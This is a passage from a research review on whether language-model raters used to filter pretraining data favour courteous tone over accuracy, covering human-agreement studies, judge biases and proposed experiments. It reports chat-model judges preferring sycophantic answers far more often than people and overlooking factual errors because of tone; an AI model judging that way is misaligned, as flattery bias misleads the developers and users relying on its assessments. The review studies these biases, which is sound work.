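
Readers also disagree with one another, which limits how well any rater can agree with them. In the study by Ali and colleagues, at least two of the three readers gave the same score on 78.5% of pages, compared with the 44% expected if they had picked scores at random. On about one page in seven, two trained readers were at least three points apart. Ali and colleagues looked at the worst cases and concluded that the educational value of those pages was a matter of opinion. The readers were the researchers' colleagues, mostly computer scientists, and some had co-written the paper, so schoolteachers might have scored the pages differently.

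Peng and colleagues report the most impressive agreement, but their test was the weakest. GPT-4's ratings matched the majority of their readers more than 95% of the time on pages deliberately chosen as clear cases, which a filter rarely gets wrong. The sample left out borderline pages, the only ones where a bonus for tone could change the decision. Peng and colleagues call the check subjective and hope that others will develop a more rigorous one.

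### Generous scores and wrong rankings

A rater can be too generous and still put pages in the right order. Ali and colleagues found that Gemma was among the worst of the models they tested at matching readers' exact scores, but the best at ranking pages as readers did. They therefore judge raters by Spearman correlation, which compares only the order of two sets of scores and is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The small classifiers they trained on labels from Gemma, Llama and Mistral had correlations of 0.72 to 0.74 with the readers' scores, averaged over 35 languages.

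A rater that scores every page one point too high is a minor problem for a filter. A threshold of 3 will let in pages that deserve a 2, but a rule that keeps the top 10% will select the same pages as before. Adding points only to courteous pages is more serious because it changes their rank. Both errors can produce the same average gap between the rater's scores and human readers' scores. Telling them apart requires comparing the gap on courteous pages with the gap on blunt ones, and none of these studies reports that comparison.

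Leniency does seem to be common outside pretraining as well. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, examined models that score how relevant a passage is to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. They used 3,498 pairs of queries and passages that human assessors had already labelled. With a neutral prompt, all seven of the judges that do not reason at length before answering were more lenient than the assessors. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored the passages 0.543 points too high on average. (Zhang and Li treat an eighth judge, a reasoning model, separately.)

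Preference tuning might teach a model to give generous ratings, but the judges include no base model to compare against. The human assessors could also be unusually strict. Zhang and Li point out that their results might reverse with another set of human labels.

The politeness in their title is that of the prompt. The judges saw the same passages each time, with requests that ranged from telling them not to waste the user's time to saying how incredibly grateful the user would be. The study therefore doesn't measure a tone bonus for the text itself. It is useful here because it shows how a change in strictness can pass for better judgement. Let Δ be a judge's leniency under a neutral prompt, and let *D* be the change in its average score when the tone of the prompt changes. Its distance from the human average then changes by

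A = |Δ + D| − |Δ|

A rude prompt can change *A* without making a judge any better or worse at telling relevant passages from irrelevant ones. To use invented numbers, suppose the prompt lowers a judge's scores by 0.2 points. A judge that was 0.5 points too lenient moves closer to the assessors, and *A* is −0.2. A judge that was already 0.1 points too strict moves further away, and *A* is +0.2.

DeepSeek's judge behaved like the first of these, becoming stricter with both very rude and very deferential prompts. Its agreement with the assessors rose by about 0.05 on Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Most of the other judges barely changed. Across the seven judges, agreement tended to rise when *A* was negative and fall when it was positive, with a rank correlation of −0.68 when Zhang and Li measured the two on separate sets of queries. The quality of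 the resulting search rankings hardly changed, by at most 0.011 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, although some passages swapped places.

The same caution applies to tuning a rater's prompt until its scores match those of human readers. The match may improve because the average score fell, while the rater still scores the same kinds of page higher. Zhang and Li acknowledge that the tone experiment also has a flaw, since the rude prompts included an instruction to skip explanations and so changed more than tone.

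### Whether readers pick the text that trains the best model

If people could recognise good training text, agreement with them would be a reason to trust a filter. In an appendix to *DataComp-LM*, Li and colleagues tested whether people can. They asked 16 AI students and professors whether each of 499 pages would be useful for training a language model, then compared the answers with several filters' scores. For each filter, they had also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on the pages it selected.

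Agreement with the human readers was measured by ROC-AUC, the chance that a filter scores a randomly chosen good page above a randomly chosen bad one. Random guessing gives 50%. Ask-LLM, the method that uses the probability of "yes", agreed most with the readers, at about 82%. But the model trained on the pages it selected scored only about 28.5 on CORE, while several fastText classifiers produced models that scored above 31. The fastText classifiers agreed less with the readers, and those that produced the best and worst models had almost the same agreement, about 73%. Among these filters, agreement with human readers did not predict which would produce the best model.

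Ask-LLM had an advantage in this comparison because its prompt and the readers' instructions list nearly the same criteria. Li and colleagues ran it with Mistral-7B-Instruct and their own prompt, which asks whether a page has a clear structure or useful facts, whether it could teach a model to write letters, poems and emails, and whether it is free of harmful content. The readers' instructions also mention writing a letter or a poem, replying to an email, and harmful content. Mistral should therefore agree with the readers more often than a word-counting classifier that was not given the list. The 82% partly measures how well Mistral followed the instructions.

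The readers' labels were also noisy. All three readers agreed on only 281 of the 499 pages, and pairs of readers agreed 71% of the time on a yes-or-no question. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 281 undisputed pages and still found no clear relationship between agreement with the readers and results on most tests. Higher agreement went with slightly better results on StrategyQA and worse results on SQuAD, both question-answering tests. Li and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that people choose too narrow a range of text, as *QuRating* suggests of its own top-rated pages.

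Suppose a developer found that a rater scored courteous pages higher than human readers did, and corrected the rater until its scores matched theirs. These experiments give no evidence that filtering data with the corrected rater would produce a better model.

### Agreement on a question that leaves out truth

None of these comparisons shows that highly rated pages are accurate, because they hardly test accuracy. Two of them gave readers FineWeb-Edu's rubric, which doesn't mention truth. Li and colleagues' instructions cover harmful content, open-ended tasks and the skills the trained model will need, but don't tell readers to check claims. One of their examples of a good page is a generic article on the pros and cons of travel books, which includes the claim that e-book guides are very expensive. Peng and colleagues' "Accuracy" criterion may be an exception, but that check covered only 20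 pages.

People could notice errors without being asked. Ali and colleagues' group included a physicist, who would presumably have marked down a page that blames summer on the Earth's distance from the Sun. A reader who shares the misconception would have no reason to do so. If that reader also enjoys the page's friendly manner, the human score will be too high for the same reasons that a model's might be. Models are thought to have learned this taste from people through preference tuning, so high agreement between human and model scores may mean only that both make the same mistake.

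Ali and colleagues have published their readers' scores, which would allow a better check with little extra work. New readers could look up the claims on each of the 511 pages and mark the page separately for accuracy and courtesy. A regression of the language model's score on both marks would then estimate how many points the model adds for courtesy when accuracy is equal. The sample may be too small, however, because the regression would need enough pages that are friendly and wrong, or blunt and right, and the researchers chose these pages for their educational scores alone.

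## Tests of whether tuned judges reward tone over accuracy

Chat models could have learned to favor agreeable text from the preference data that developers used to tune them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* looks for this and similar biases in a set of preference data, in reward models trained on it, and in chat models working as judges. It changes one feature of an answer at a time. It also cites earlier work that had found sycophancy in preference models, including *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which Sharma and colleagues first released in 2023.

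### Flattery and vagueness

A flattering answer may also be longer or better organised, so counting the answers people preferred can't show how much the flattery mattered. The researchers had a language model rewrite each answer to exaggerate one of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. They then had it rewrite the exaggerated version into a plain one and compared the two rewrites. Since the model wrote both versions, its habits should not explain a difference between them.

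For each feature they used 100 questions, and three people judged each pair of answers. They report two measures:

skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the exaggerated version

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model disagrees with the majority of people

The questions in the sycophancy test contained opinions, such as that modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. The chat models used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

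Skew is the more useful measure here. If a model prefers the sycophantic version with frequency *s*, people do so with frequency *h*, and the two choices are unrelated, they disagree on a share of pairs equal to

s(1 − h) + h(1 − s)

When *h* is 0.5, this equals 0.5 for any value of *s*, so a judge that strongly favors flattery would have the same miscalibration as one unaffected by it.

The researchers also tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data. Unlike the chat models, these preferred sycophantic answers no more often than people did, but they disagreed with people more than half the time on vagueness and on jargon. The sycophancy result fits poorly with the simplest explanation, that annotators reward flattery and reward models pass that preference on. At least in this collection, the annotators' choices did not produce an unusual preference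 for flattery. The chat models may have acquired theirs from other preference data, example conversations, or the web, but the experiment can't separate these sources because it included no base model.

Small biases in the data may still grow in training. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, annotators chose the answer with list formatting 65.5% of the time when only one answer had it, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had it. On the edited pairs, the amount of a feature had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's choices. Lists and technical terms are easy to detect, so a model can learn to rely on them much more than annotators did.

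Vagueness may be the most damaging of the five features in a filter. In one of the paper's examples, an answer says that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being" instead of saying that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes. The researchers suggest that annotators penalise such vague answers less because they contain little that could be false. A rater with the same bias could fill a corpus with accurate pages that teach very little.

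Developers can correct such biases by training the reward model on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer is the rejected one. This reduced miscalibration by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, with almost no change in the reward models' general performance. For sycophancy, though, miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The reward models had started out choosing sycophantic answers slightly less often than people did, and the extra training widened that gap. The correction can therefore make a preference-trained model worse if developers wrongly assume that it favors flattery.

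### How judges react to emotional answers

Agreeing with a user is different from writing in a pleasant tone. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested tone as one of twelve possible biases in a framework called CALM. They had GPT-4-Turbo write two correct answers to each of a set of mathematics and science questions, one clearer than the other. GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote one answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, with instructions to keep its content and length the same. Six judges chose between the answers before and after the rewrite.

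Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested newer judges on the same rewrites, which Ye and colleagues had released for 150 questions. Five of the judges were 2026 chat models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Lukassen and colleagues also shuffled the order of the answers, because the released data always put the better one first. The table gives the share of verdicts that stayed the same after the rewrite, as the median across each study's judges.

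| Tone | Added to the better answer, six judges of 2024 | Added to the better answer, five judges of 2026 | Added to the worse answer, six judges of 2024 | Added to the worse answer, five judges of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 73% | 56% | 91% | 98% |
| Sad | 31% | 25% | 92% | 99% |
| Angry | 32% | 20% | 95% | 99% |
| Fearful | 27% | 24% | 93% | 98% |

The judges preferred neutral wording. Adding any of the four tones to the better answer often made the judges switch to the worse one, while adding a tone to the worse answer rarely helped it. The median judge of 2026 picked the better answer 97% of the time before the rewrites, but only 30% of the time, which is below chance, when that answer had an emotional tone. The rate with an emotional tone ranged from 18% for GPT-6.1 Sol to 42% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Random variation explains very little of this drop, since all five judges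 repeated at least 97% of their verdicts on these questions when given the same prompt again.

A cheerful tone hurt answers the least, and an angry tone hurt them the most with the newer judges. Neither study compared cheerful answers with angry ones, but the median judge of 2026 changed its verdict on 44% of the cheerful answers and 80% of the angry ones. A cheerful answer would therefore probably beat an angry one with the same content, although plain text does better than both.

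How much of the effect is due to tone is uncertain. Many of the "worse" answers were slangy or muddled. One works out the price of a pen by saying "boom, you got the mag price". If the cheerful rewrite had changed only the mood, it would be strange for a judge to choose such answers over clear, cheerful ones so often. The test had no neutral rewrite to show how much damage GPT-4-Turbo did just by rewriting. Lukassen and colleagues also found that some rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict and others almost none. In their statistical model, the prompt accounted for 90% of the variation in which verdicts the newer chat models changed. They conclude that some questions may be hard for any judge, or some rewrites may have altered more than the tone, and that a cleaner test would have to hold clarity fixed.

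GPT-4o was a judge in both the sycophancy test and the tone tests. It was among the judges that strongly preferred sycophantic answers, yet Ye and colleagues found that it stopped choosing the better answer in 27% of cases when that answer was made cheerful. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4o rewarded agreement with the user's opinion in the sycophancy test and that warmth had little effect. This remains a guess, because rewriting the answers to be sycophantic added both agreement and warmth.

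The newer judges also penalized padding and invented citations. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer with redundant sentences, the median accuracy of the 2026 judges fell from 97% to 85%. On ordinary user requests, adding an invented citation to the better of two answers lowered median accuracy from 67% to 31%, while adding one to the worse answer raised it to 89%. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead rewarded both padding and citations. A few lines of thanks at the end of a web page are also a kind of padding, and whether they raise or lower its rating may depend on the year the developer chose the rater.

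### Tone against a factual error

In the tone tests, both answers were correct. Tone therefore competed with clarity and never had the chance to outweigh a mistake.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, tested the effects of tone and factual errors in the same experiment. Their judges scored one answer at a time from 1 to 10, which is closer to rating pretraining data than choosing between two answers is. For each of 50 questions, they prepared a clean answer and eleven altered ones, each with a single kind of flaw or distraction. One kind was tone, which they define to include emotion and polite, agreeable and empathic wording. The judges were three prompted chat models and three smaller models that their developers had trained specifically for judging.

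Factual errors caused some of the largest drops in score. With a detailed rubric, they lowered the average score from 9.12 to 4.00 when GPT-4o was the judge, from 9.20 to 3.38 with GPT-5.1, and from 8.96 to 3.22 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Padding lowered GPT-4o's ratings by only about a third of a point. Gao and colleagues group tone with padding and elaborate wording as "implicit biases", and they found judges less sensitive to these than to features such as false references. They also report that almost every kind of altered answer scored below the clean one. On these numbers, a correct answer would have to lose more than five points for its style before it scored as low as one with factual errors.

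However, no altered answer combined a factual error with a pleasant tone, and the scores seem to conflict with the researchers' account of how they chose the answers. They describe keeping an altered answer only if GPT-4o had scored it 9 or above, and sending it back for improvement otherwise. Yet GPT-4o later gave the answers with factual errors an average of 4.00. Either the selection was looser than described, or GPT-4o's score for the same wrong answer can differ by about five points between occasions. If the second explanation is right, the drop reflects the scoring conditions as much as GPT-4o's ability to recognise errors.

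In a related test by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo replaced the better answer's reasoning with nonsense but kept its correct conclusion. The 2026 judges then preferred the other answer in 89% to 97% of cases, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did so in 62%. But the nonsense is obvious. One answer calculates the price of a magazine by dividing by the number of unicorn horns in a fairy's tale. A judge is far more likely to miss the popular mistake about the seasons.

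An example from Ye and colleagues shows how this can happen. The question is whether "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page that runs from "lever" to "litter". The better answer is a correct no, but its explanation wrongly places "laughter" after "litter" in the alphabet, when it comes before "lever". Claude 3.5 Sonnet called this explanation accurate and chose the answer over a chattier one with the same mistake. GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote the better answer in an angry tone. Claude still called it accurate, and even "more direct and technically precise", but switched to the chattier answer because a "confrontational tone might be off-putting to some users".

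Here the judge based its verdict on tone and missed an error that anyone who knows the alphabet can check. Neither answer deserved credit for accuracy, so the judge did not choose a polite falsehood over a rude truth. But the case suggests that a judge that deducted, say, five points for a detected error and half a point for a rude tone could still make that choice when it missed the error.

Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on either 50 clean answers or 50 biased answers that had scored highly, then had judges score the results. GPT-4o gave the model trained on clean answers 8.86 and the one trained on biased answers 8.46. JudgeLM, a specialised judge, gave them 8.51 and 8.57. Gao and colleagues conclude that biased training data consistently did worse, but JudgeLM's scores don't support this, and GPT-4o's support it only in part. When the researchers added 1,000 general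 training examples to each set, GPT-4o scored the model trained on biased answers slightly higher, at 8.79 against 8.74. In any case, fifty examples in the last stage of training are a poor guide to the effect of trillions of tokens in pretraining.

### Labels for offensive and opinionated text

Social scientists use language models to label posts by topic or attitude. This resembles rating web pages more than judging answers does, because the model is asked about a text that wasn't written for it. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) examined such labels for social-desirability bias, the tendency to give the response that seems proper instead of the one that fits the text best. He tested Zephyr, Mistral-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Instruct, all with seven billion parameters, on tweets that already had reference labels. The table shows the models' results with a neutral prompt.

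| Model | Offensive tweets missed | Inoffensive tweets flagged | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets flagged as hateful | Tweets labelled as opposing abortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 72.9% | 3.1% | 31.6% | 23.9% | 27.9% |
| Mistral | 31.2% | 16.5% | 5.1% | 60.4% | 43.9% |
| Qwen | 26.3% | 18.1% | 6.5% | 53.3% | 43.9% |

According to the reference labels, 67.5% of the tweets about abortion opposed it. All three models labeled a smaller share as opposed and overused the label for tweets that take no side. Zephyr rarely labeled tweets offensive, whereas Mistral and Qwen labeled more than half of the harmless tweets in the hate-speech test as hateful. But in the offensive-language test, Mistral and Qwen missed offensive tweets at a higher rate than they wrongly flagged inoffensive ones.

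An overall count can hide these errors. If a share *g* of the tweets is hateful, the share that a model labels as hateful is

g × (1 − share of hateful tweets missed) + (1 − g) × share of other tweets flagged

With *g* at 43%, Zephyr's figures give 0.43 × 0.684 + 0.57 × 0.239, or 43%. The total is correct even though Zephyr misses almost a third of the hateful tweets, because it wrongly flags an equal number of harmless ones. A developer who checked only how many pages a rater marks as offensive could overlook the same kind of error.

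If a developer used Zephyr to filter out offensive text, its errors would let most of the rude text through. Using Mistral to filter out hateful text would also remove a great deal of harmless text. Mistral's results on hate speech fit the common worry that tuned models are too squeamish, but Zephyr's results on offensive language show the opposite, even though Kotte describes Zephyr as the heavily preference-optimised model. He also warns that the three models differ in their pretraining and in several stages of tuning, so preference tuning alone can't explain the contrast.

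Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. Kotte tried adding language about safety and fairness, telling the model it was a deterministic labelling function instead of a helpful assistant, and letting it reason briefly before answering. The safety language reduced Mistral's estimate of opposition to abortion from 43.9% to 37.1%, further from the truth. Reasoning raised Mistral's estimate to 53.9%, the best result of any model and prompt, but lowered Qwen's to 40.7%. On hate speech, all three changes brought Mistral's and Qwen's estimates closer to the true 43%, but none fell below 65%.

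*QuRating* told GPT-3.5 that it was a helpful assistant, and a developer might hope to remove a bias toward polite text by dropping that line. In Kotte's test, however, the labelling-function prompt, which dropped the assistant role, made Zephyr even less likely to use the harmful labels. Changing the rater's role can evidently change its errors, but the developer would have to measure in which direction.

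### From answers to web pages

The preference for sycophantic answers is the least likely of these findings to carry over to raters. In that test, the judge saw a user's opinion and an answer that endorsed it, but a web page usually has no user to please. The figure of 75% to 85% is therefore almost no help in predicting how a rater will score most pages. Exceptions include forum threads, where a rater might prefer replies that flatter the person who asked.

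A bias toward majority opinion could affect ratings even when no user is involved. In the closest test of this, Lukassen and colleagues added a sentence claiming that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer. After allowing for chance, this changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts for the 2026 judges and 15 in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But pages that repeat a popular belief don't usually include such a claim. A rater could score such a page higher because the belief is familiar from its training data, and this test would not detect that.

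Web pages have a tone, so a judge's reaction to tone could affect how it rates them, depending on the rubric. The judges in the two tone studies were told to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, and to ignore the order, length and names of the assistants, but their instructions did not mention tone. Claude's reason for rejecting the angry answer, that it might put some users off, would apply equally well to pupils under FineWeb-Edu's criterion of being "appropriate for educational use". It would be less relevant under a rubric that covers only the soundness of the reasoning.

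Splitting the rubric into separate questions may not remove tone bias. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return only a probability for each permitted answer, much as Ask-LLM uses the probability of "yes". Giving the better answer an emotional tone reduced a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. All eight models were still biased by tone when the researchers asked about each of the six criteria separately and averaged the results. Pipelines such as DataMan and CuraWeb also combine scores on several criteria, so a bias against angry writing could lower many of a page's scores at once.

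Some of the judges in these studies are closely related to models that have rated pretraining data. GPT-4o, which labelled the pages for CuraWeb, picked the better answer 99% of the time when that answer was neutral and 38% when it was emotional. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which rated text for *QuRating*, the figures were 87% and 71%, the smallest drop of any chat model in the study. Neither tone study tested Llama, the model family used to rate FineWeb-Edu, as a judge.

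The task format also matters. When a judge must choose between two answers, a slight dislike of one can reverse the verdict, but on a scale from 0 to 5 the same dislike might disappear in rounding. The tone results therefore apply more directly to *QuRating*, which uses paired comparisons, than to FineWeb-Edu. Still, while most of the cues that Lukassen and colleagues tried mainly changed verdicts that the typed decision models had been unsure about, an emotional tone on the better answer also reversed confident ones.

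If raters react to tone as these judges do, they are probably biased towards detached prose and would mark down angry pages most and cheerful pages less. This is consistent with filter classifiers giving higher scores to pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia. The two invented pages about the seasons would both lose points for tone, and the blunt, correct page would lose more. The courteous page would score higher overall only if the rater missed the error in its explanation or gave the error less weight than the other page's rudeness.

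No published experiment seems to have given raters accurate rude pages and inaccurate polite ones, although the literature on judges is large enough for one to have gone unnoticed. It would not be expensive. A researcher could write each page in four versions, courteous or blunt and right or wrong, and have a rater score them all under a real rubric. Two averages over the pages would then be enough:

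tone effect = average score of the courteous versions − average score of the blunt versions

accuracy effect = average score of the correct versions − average score of the wrong versions

On average, the rater scores a courteous wrong page above a blunt correct one if the tone effect is larger than the accuracy effect. If the difference between a page's courteous and blunt scores has a standard deviation of 0.8 across pages, about 500 pages, or 2,000 ratings, would give an 80% chance of detecting a tone effect of 0.1 points. A neutral fifth version would show whether courtesy raises scores or rudeness only lowers them. The errors should include mistakes that many people make, such as the one about the seasons, because a wrong date for a famous battle is too easy to catch.

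## What happens when the rater is changed

Scoring courteous and blunt versions of the same pages would show whether a rater scores courteous text higher, but not why. To find the cause, researchers need to change the rater. If preference tuning causes the higher scores, a chat model should keep more courteous pages than a base model that rates the same crawl. Several groups have swapped one rater for another or relabelled the same pages with a different model, but they did so for other reasons and didn't measure tone.

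### A base model as the rater

AutoDS, which compares the "YES" and "NO" logits of the base model Qwen-72B, is the clearest example of rating without any tuning. Zhang and colleagues use a base model partly because they distrust human labels and partly because a developer could then have a model's latest checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, choose the text for that model's next stage of pretraining. They didn't try this. In their experiments, Qwen chose text for three other models. The published version, *Autonomous Data Selection with Zero-shot Generative Classifiers for Mathematical Texts* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), still presents the absence of human annotation as what sets the method apart.

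Qwen rated 6.32 million mathematical web pages from OpenWebMath, 1.54 million scientific papers, and 3.40 million files of mathematical code. The training experiments used only the web pages. In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained three pretrained base models on about 2.5 billion more tokens each and tested them on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Model | MATH score before | After random OpenWebMath pages | After text with top *QuRating* scores | After pages chosen by AutoDS |
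|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 11.0 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 2.9 | 5.1 | 2.9 | 7.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.9 | 14.3 | 12.9 | 16.1 |

Pages selected by AutoDS beat random pages from the same corpus by 0.9 to 2.6 points, and Mistral-7B needed less than half as much of the selected text to match the score it reached with random pages. Averaged over ten tests, which also cover general knowledge and reading, the lead was only 0.2 to 0.5 points.

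The base model's large lead over GPT-3.5 in the *QuRating* column can't be credited to the rater alone, because the texts came from different sources. The *QuRating* text came from a general corpus, and mathematical web pages unsurprisingly teach more mathematics. Zhang and colleagues also took only the texts with the highest scores for educational value, a setting that *QuRating* found to be worse than random selection. The obvious way to test whether avoiding human preferences helped would have been to run a tuned version of Qwen-72B on the same pages with the same prompt, but the main experiments don't include one.

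StackExchange, mathhelpforum.com and physicsforums.com had the highest proportions of top-scoring pages among the sites that appear most often in OpenWebMath. People on such forums often answer curtly, so Qwen evidently didn't score pages highly only if they had a patient tone. But a chat model with a rubric about mathematics might have chosen the same forums.

### Instruction-tuned raters of five sizes

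Sachdeva and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison, varying only the rater's size. Their five raters were all Flan-T5 models with the same instruction tuning and no preference tuning, and all were given the same prompt. The smallest had 60 million parameters.

Sachdeva and colleagues trained a 60-million-parameter model and an 800-million-parameter model on each rater's selection, then ranked the raters by how well each model did. Larger raters ranked higher when the trained model was larger. For training speed, the smallest Flan-T5 was the best rater for the small model, and XL, the second-largest, was the best for the larger model. Even the smallest rater chose better text than perplexity filters that used much bigger models.

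A rater's size can therefore affect how useful its selected data is, even when the tuning is the same. DataComp-LM's developers later got a much weaker result from Ask-LLM with Mistral-7B-Instruct. The different rater could have been the reason, but they had also changed the prompt, the corpus and the models they trained.

Size isn't a reliable guide to a rater's judgement either. Ali and colleagues tested how well twelve candidate raters matched human readers in 35 languages, and published the average, lowest and highest p-value of each rater's correlations. Each correlation was based on about the same number of pages, so a smaller p-value means a stronger correlation. By this measure, Gemma 2 matched the readers better with 9 billion parameters than with 27 billion, and Qwen 2.5 did better with 7 billion than with 14 billion. This held in both the best and the worst language for each model.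 In the Llama family, though, the largest model did best.

### Different chat models on the same pages

Hugging Face used Llama 3 to label pages for FineWeb-Edu's classifier. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) had two other chat models, Mixtral 8x22B Instruct and NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct, score the same 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5. They then trained a small classifier on each set of scores. NVIDIA's software documentation (*nemo_curator.stages.text.classifiers.fineweb_edu*) confirms that these classifiers were trained on the same text samples as FineWeb-Edu's.

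Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested these three classifiers on pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia. The rewriting raised the average scores from NVIDIA's two classifiers slightly more than those from FineWeb-Edu's, so the labelling model may affect how much a filter rewards an encyclopaedic style.

Su and colleagues combined their two classifiers with DCLM's fastText filter because each of the three gives its highest scores to different pages. Each classifier sorts the crawl into twenty groups, each with about 5% of the pages, and a page goes into the best group that any of the three gave it. The combined top group would hold about 5% of the crawl if the three top groups were identical and about 15% if they shared no pages. It holds 12.6% of the tokens.

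That suggests a good deal of disagreement, but perhaps not between the chat models. If the Mixtral and Nemotron classifiers had chosen identical pages and fastText had chosen entirely different ones, the top group would hold 10% of the pages. If those pages were about a quarter longer than average, they would contain 12.6% of the tokens.

Eight-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens scored 59.0 on MMLU with the best part of this corpus, 53.4 with DCLM and 42.9 with FineWeb-Edu. The comparison can't show which rater is best, because another language model wrote nearly half of the text in that best part, working from the selected pages.

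Taking the highest of three scores also means one classifier's mistake is enough to promote a page. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a later NVIDIA report, says the model was already in training when its developers found that these classifiers were giving high scores to uninformative translated pages, such as everyday conversations and advertisements. The report doesn't attribute the high scores to any one classifier.

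Ali and colleagues instead kept a page only if the classifiers trained on labels from Gemma, Mistral and Llama all ranked it highly. A single rater that marks a page down for its tone can then exclude it. Taking the highest score is safer for a blunt, accurate page, because the page needs only one rater that doesn't penalize its tone.

### How much agreement between raters is worth

Gemma, Mistral and Llama ranked pages in similar orders, with a Spearman correlation of 0.83. Small classifiers trained on their ratings had even more similar rankings, with a correlation of over 0.87. The choice of rater could still change about a third of a strictly filtered corpus, because a strict filter keeps only the top of the ranking. If two raters' scores followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.83, their top tenths would share only about 61% of their pages. At 0.87, they would share about 66%.

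The raters also use the scale differently. With a fixed threshold of 3, Gemma's labels would keep the most text and Mistral's the least. Ali and colleagues therefore keep a fixed share of pages. Any comparison between a base rater and a tuned one would have to do the same, because otherwise it might only show that one gives higher scores.

The closer agreement between the small classifiers could be good news, since training on many labels averages out a rater's random mistakes. But all three classifiers use the same embedding model, so they can only respond to what that model represents. In tests of how well such classifiers match human readers, using randomly sampled training labels, changing the embedding model moved the correlation by 0.029 to 0.049, while changing the rater moved it by 0.013 to 0.021. If swapping the rater barely changes the filter, the reason may therefore be the shared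 embedding model more than any similarity between the raters.

Even perfect agreement between chat models would not clear them of a tone bonus, because a shared bonus makes them agree more. Suppose the score that rater *i* gives a page is

score = Q + b · T + eᵢ

where *Q* is the value of the content, *T* is courtesy, *b* is the tone bonus and *eᵢ* is the rater's own random error. If these are unrelated and the raters have the same bonus, the correlation between two raters is

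(var Q + b² · var T) / (var Q + b² · var T + var e)

Let content and courtesy each have a variance of 1 and the errors a variance of 0.25. Without a tone bonus, the raters correlate at 0.80. With a bonus of 0.5, they correlate at 0.83. A developer who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would prefer the biased pair. (Real raters could also reach 0.83 without any bonus, by making slightly smaller errors.)

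In this example, a rater with the same errors but no bonus would correlate with the biased raters at only 0.73, so a base model would be a useful comparison. Ali and colleagues tested twelve candidates, none of them base models. If a base model disagreed with the chat models, though, that might be because it followed the rubric less well.

### What else changes with the rater

Each of these comparisons either leaves preference tuning out or changes it together with something else.

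| Comparison | Difference in tuning | What else differs |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDS and *QuRating*, as tested by Zhang and colleagues | Base model against chat model | Family, question, scoring method, source of the text |
| Flan-T5 in five sizes | None | Size |
| FineWeb-Edu's labels and the two NVIDIA sets | Each developer's own tuning | Family, size |
| Gemma, Mistral and Llama in the study by Ali and colleagues | Each developer's own tuning | Family, size |

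A rater's model family matters because developers choose their own pretraining text as well as their own preference data. If Llama rated courteous pages higher than Mixtral did, the reason could be that Llama's pretraining text contained more of them. The scoring method matters too. Developers tend to ask chat models for a written score but use a base model's probabilities, because a base model may ramble when asked for a justification and a total.

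Sachdeva and colleagues unintentionally came close to comparing raters before and after instruction tuning. They scored 500,000 random texts with T5 models, which had only pretraining, and with Flan-T5 models of the same sizes, which had also been instruction-tuned. The two sets of scores had almost no correlation. This can't be attributed to instruction tuning, however, because the scoring method changed too. The T5 score was perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text, while the Flan-T5 score was the probability of answering "yes" to a question about the text. These two measures could easily differ even if they came from the same model.

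*Harnessing the Power of David against Goliath* (2023) seems to change the rater while keeping the scoring task the same, but it again concerns instruction tuning, and the text being filtered is machine-written instructions rather than web pages. Filtering with LLaMA-7B raised the trained model's score on one benchmark from 7.61 without filtering to 8.77. With filters that appear to be versions of LLaMA-7B further trained on various instruction sets, the score was between 8.34 and 8.85. Filtering at all therefore mattered more than which version did it. However, a rater's preference for courtesy could leave such a score unchanged.

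None of these projects had one model rate the same web pages before and after preference tuning.

### An experiment that would isolate preference tuning

The experiment needs checkpoints of a single model from every stage of its training. Olmo 3 is a natural choice because its developers have made all the stages public. The important comparison is between the checkpoints just before and just after preference tuning. Including the base model would also show whether the preference for polite text existed before any tuning.

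All checkpoints should rate the same pages with one rubric and one scoring method. Instead of asking for a written score, the researchers could read the probability of each permitted digit, rescale the six probabilities to add up to 1, and take the average:

score = 0 · P(0) + 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + 3 · P(3) + 4 · P(4) + 5 · P(5)

The prompt should be plain text, with no chat format and no statement that the model is ChatGPT or a helpful assistant. Developers use chat models with a chat format and often ask for reasons first, so the researchers should then repeat the test that way on the tuned checkpoints.

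The pages would come in the four versions that cross tone with accuracy, with people or a model from another family writing them, so that the rater doesn't meet its own style. For each page, the effect of preference tuning on the tone bonus is

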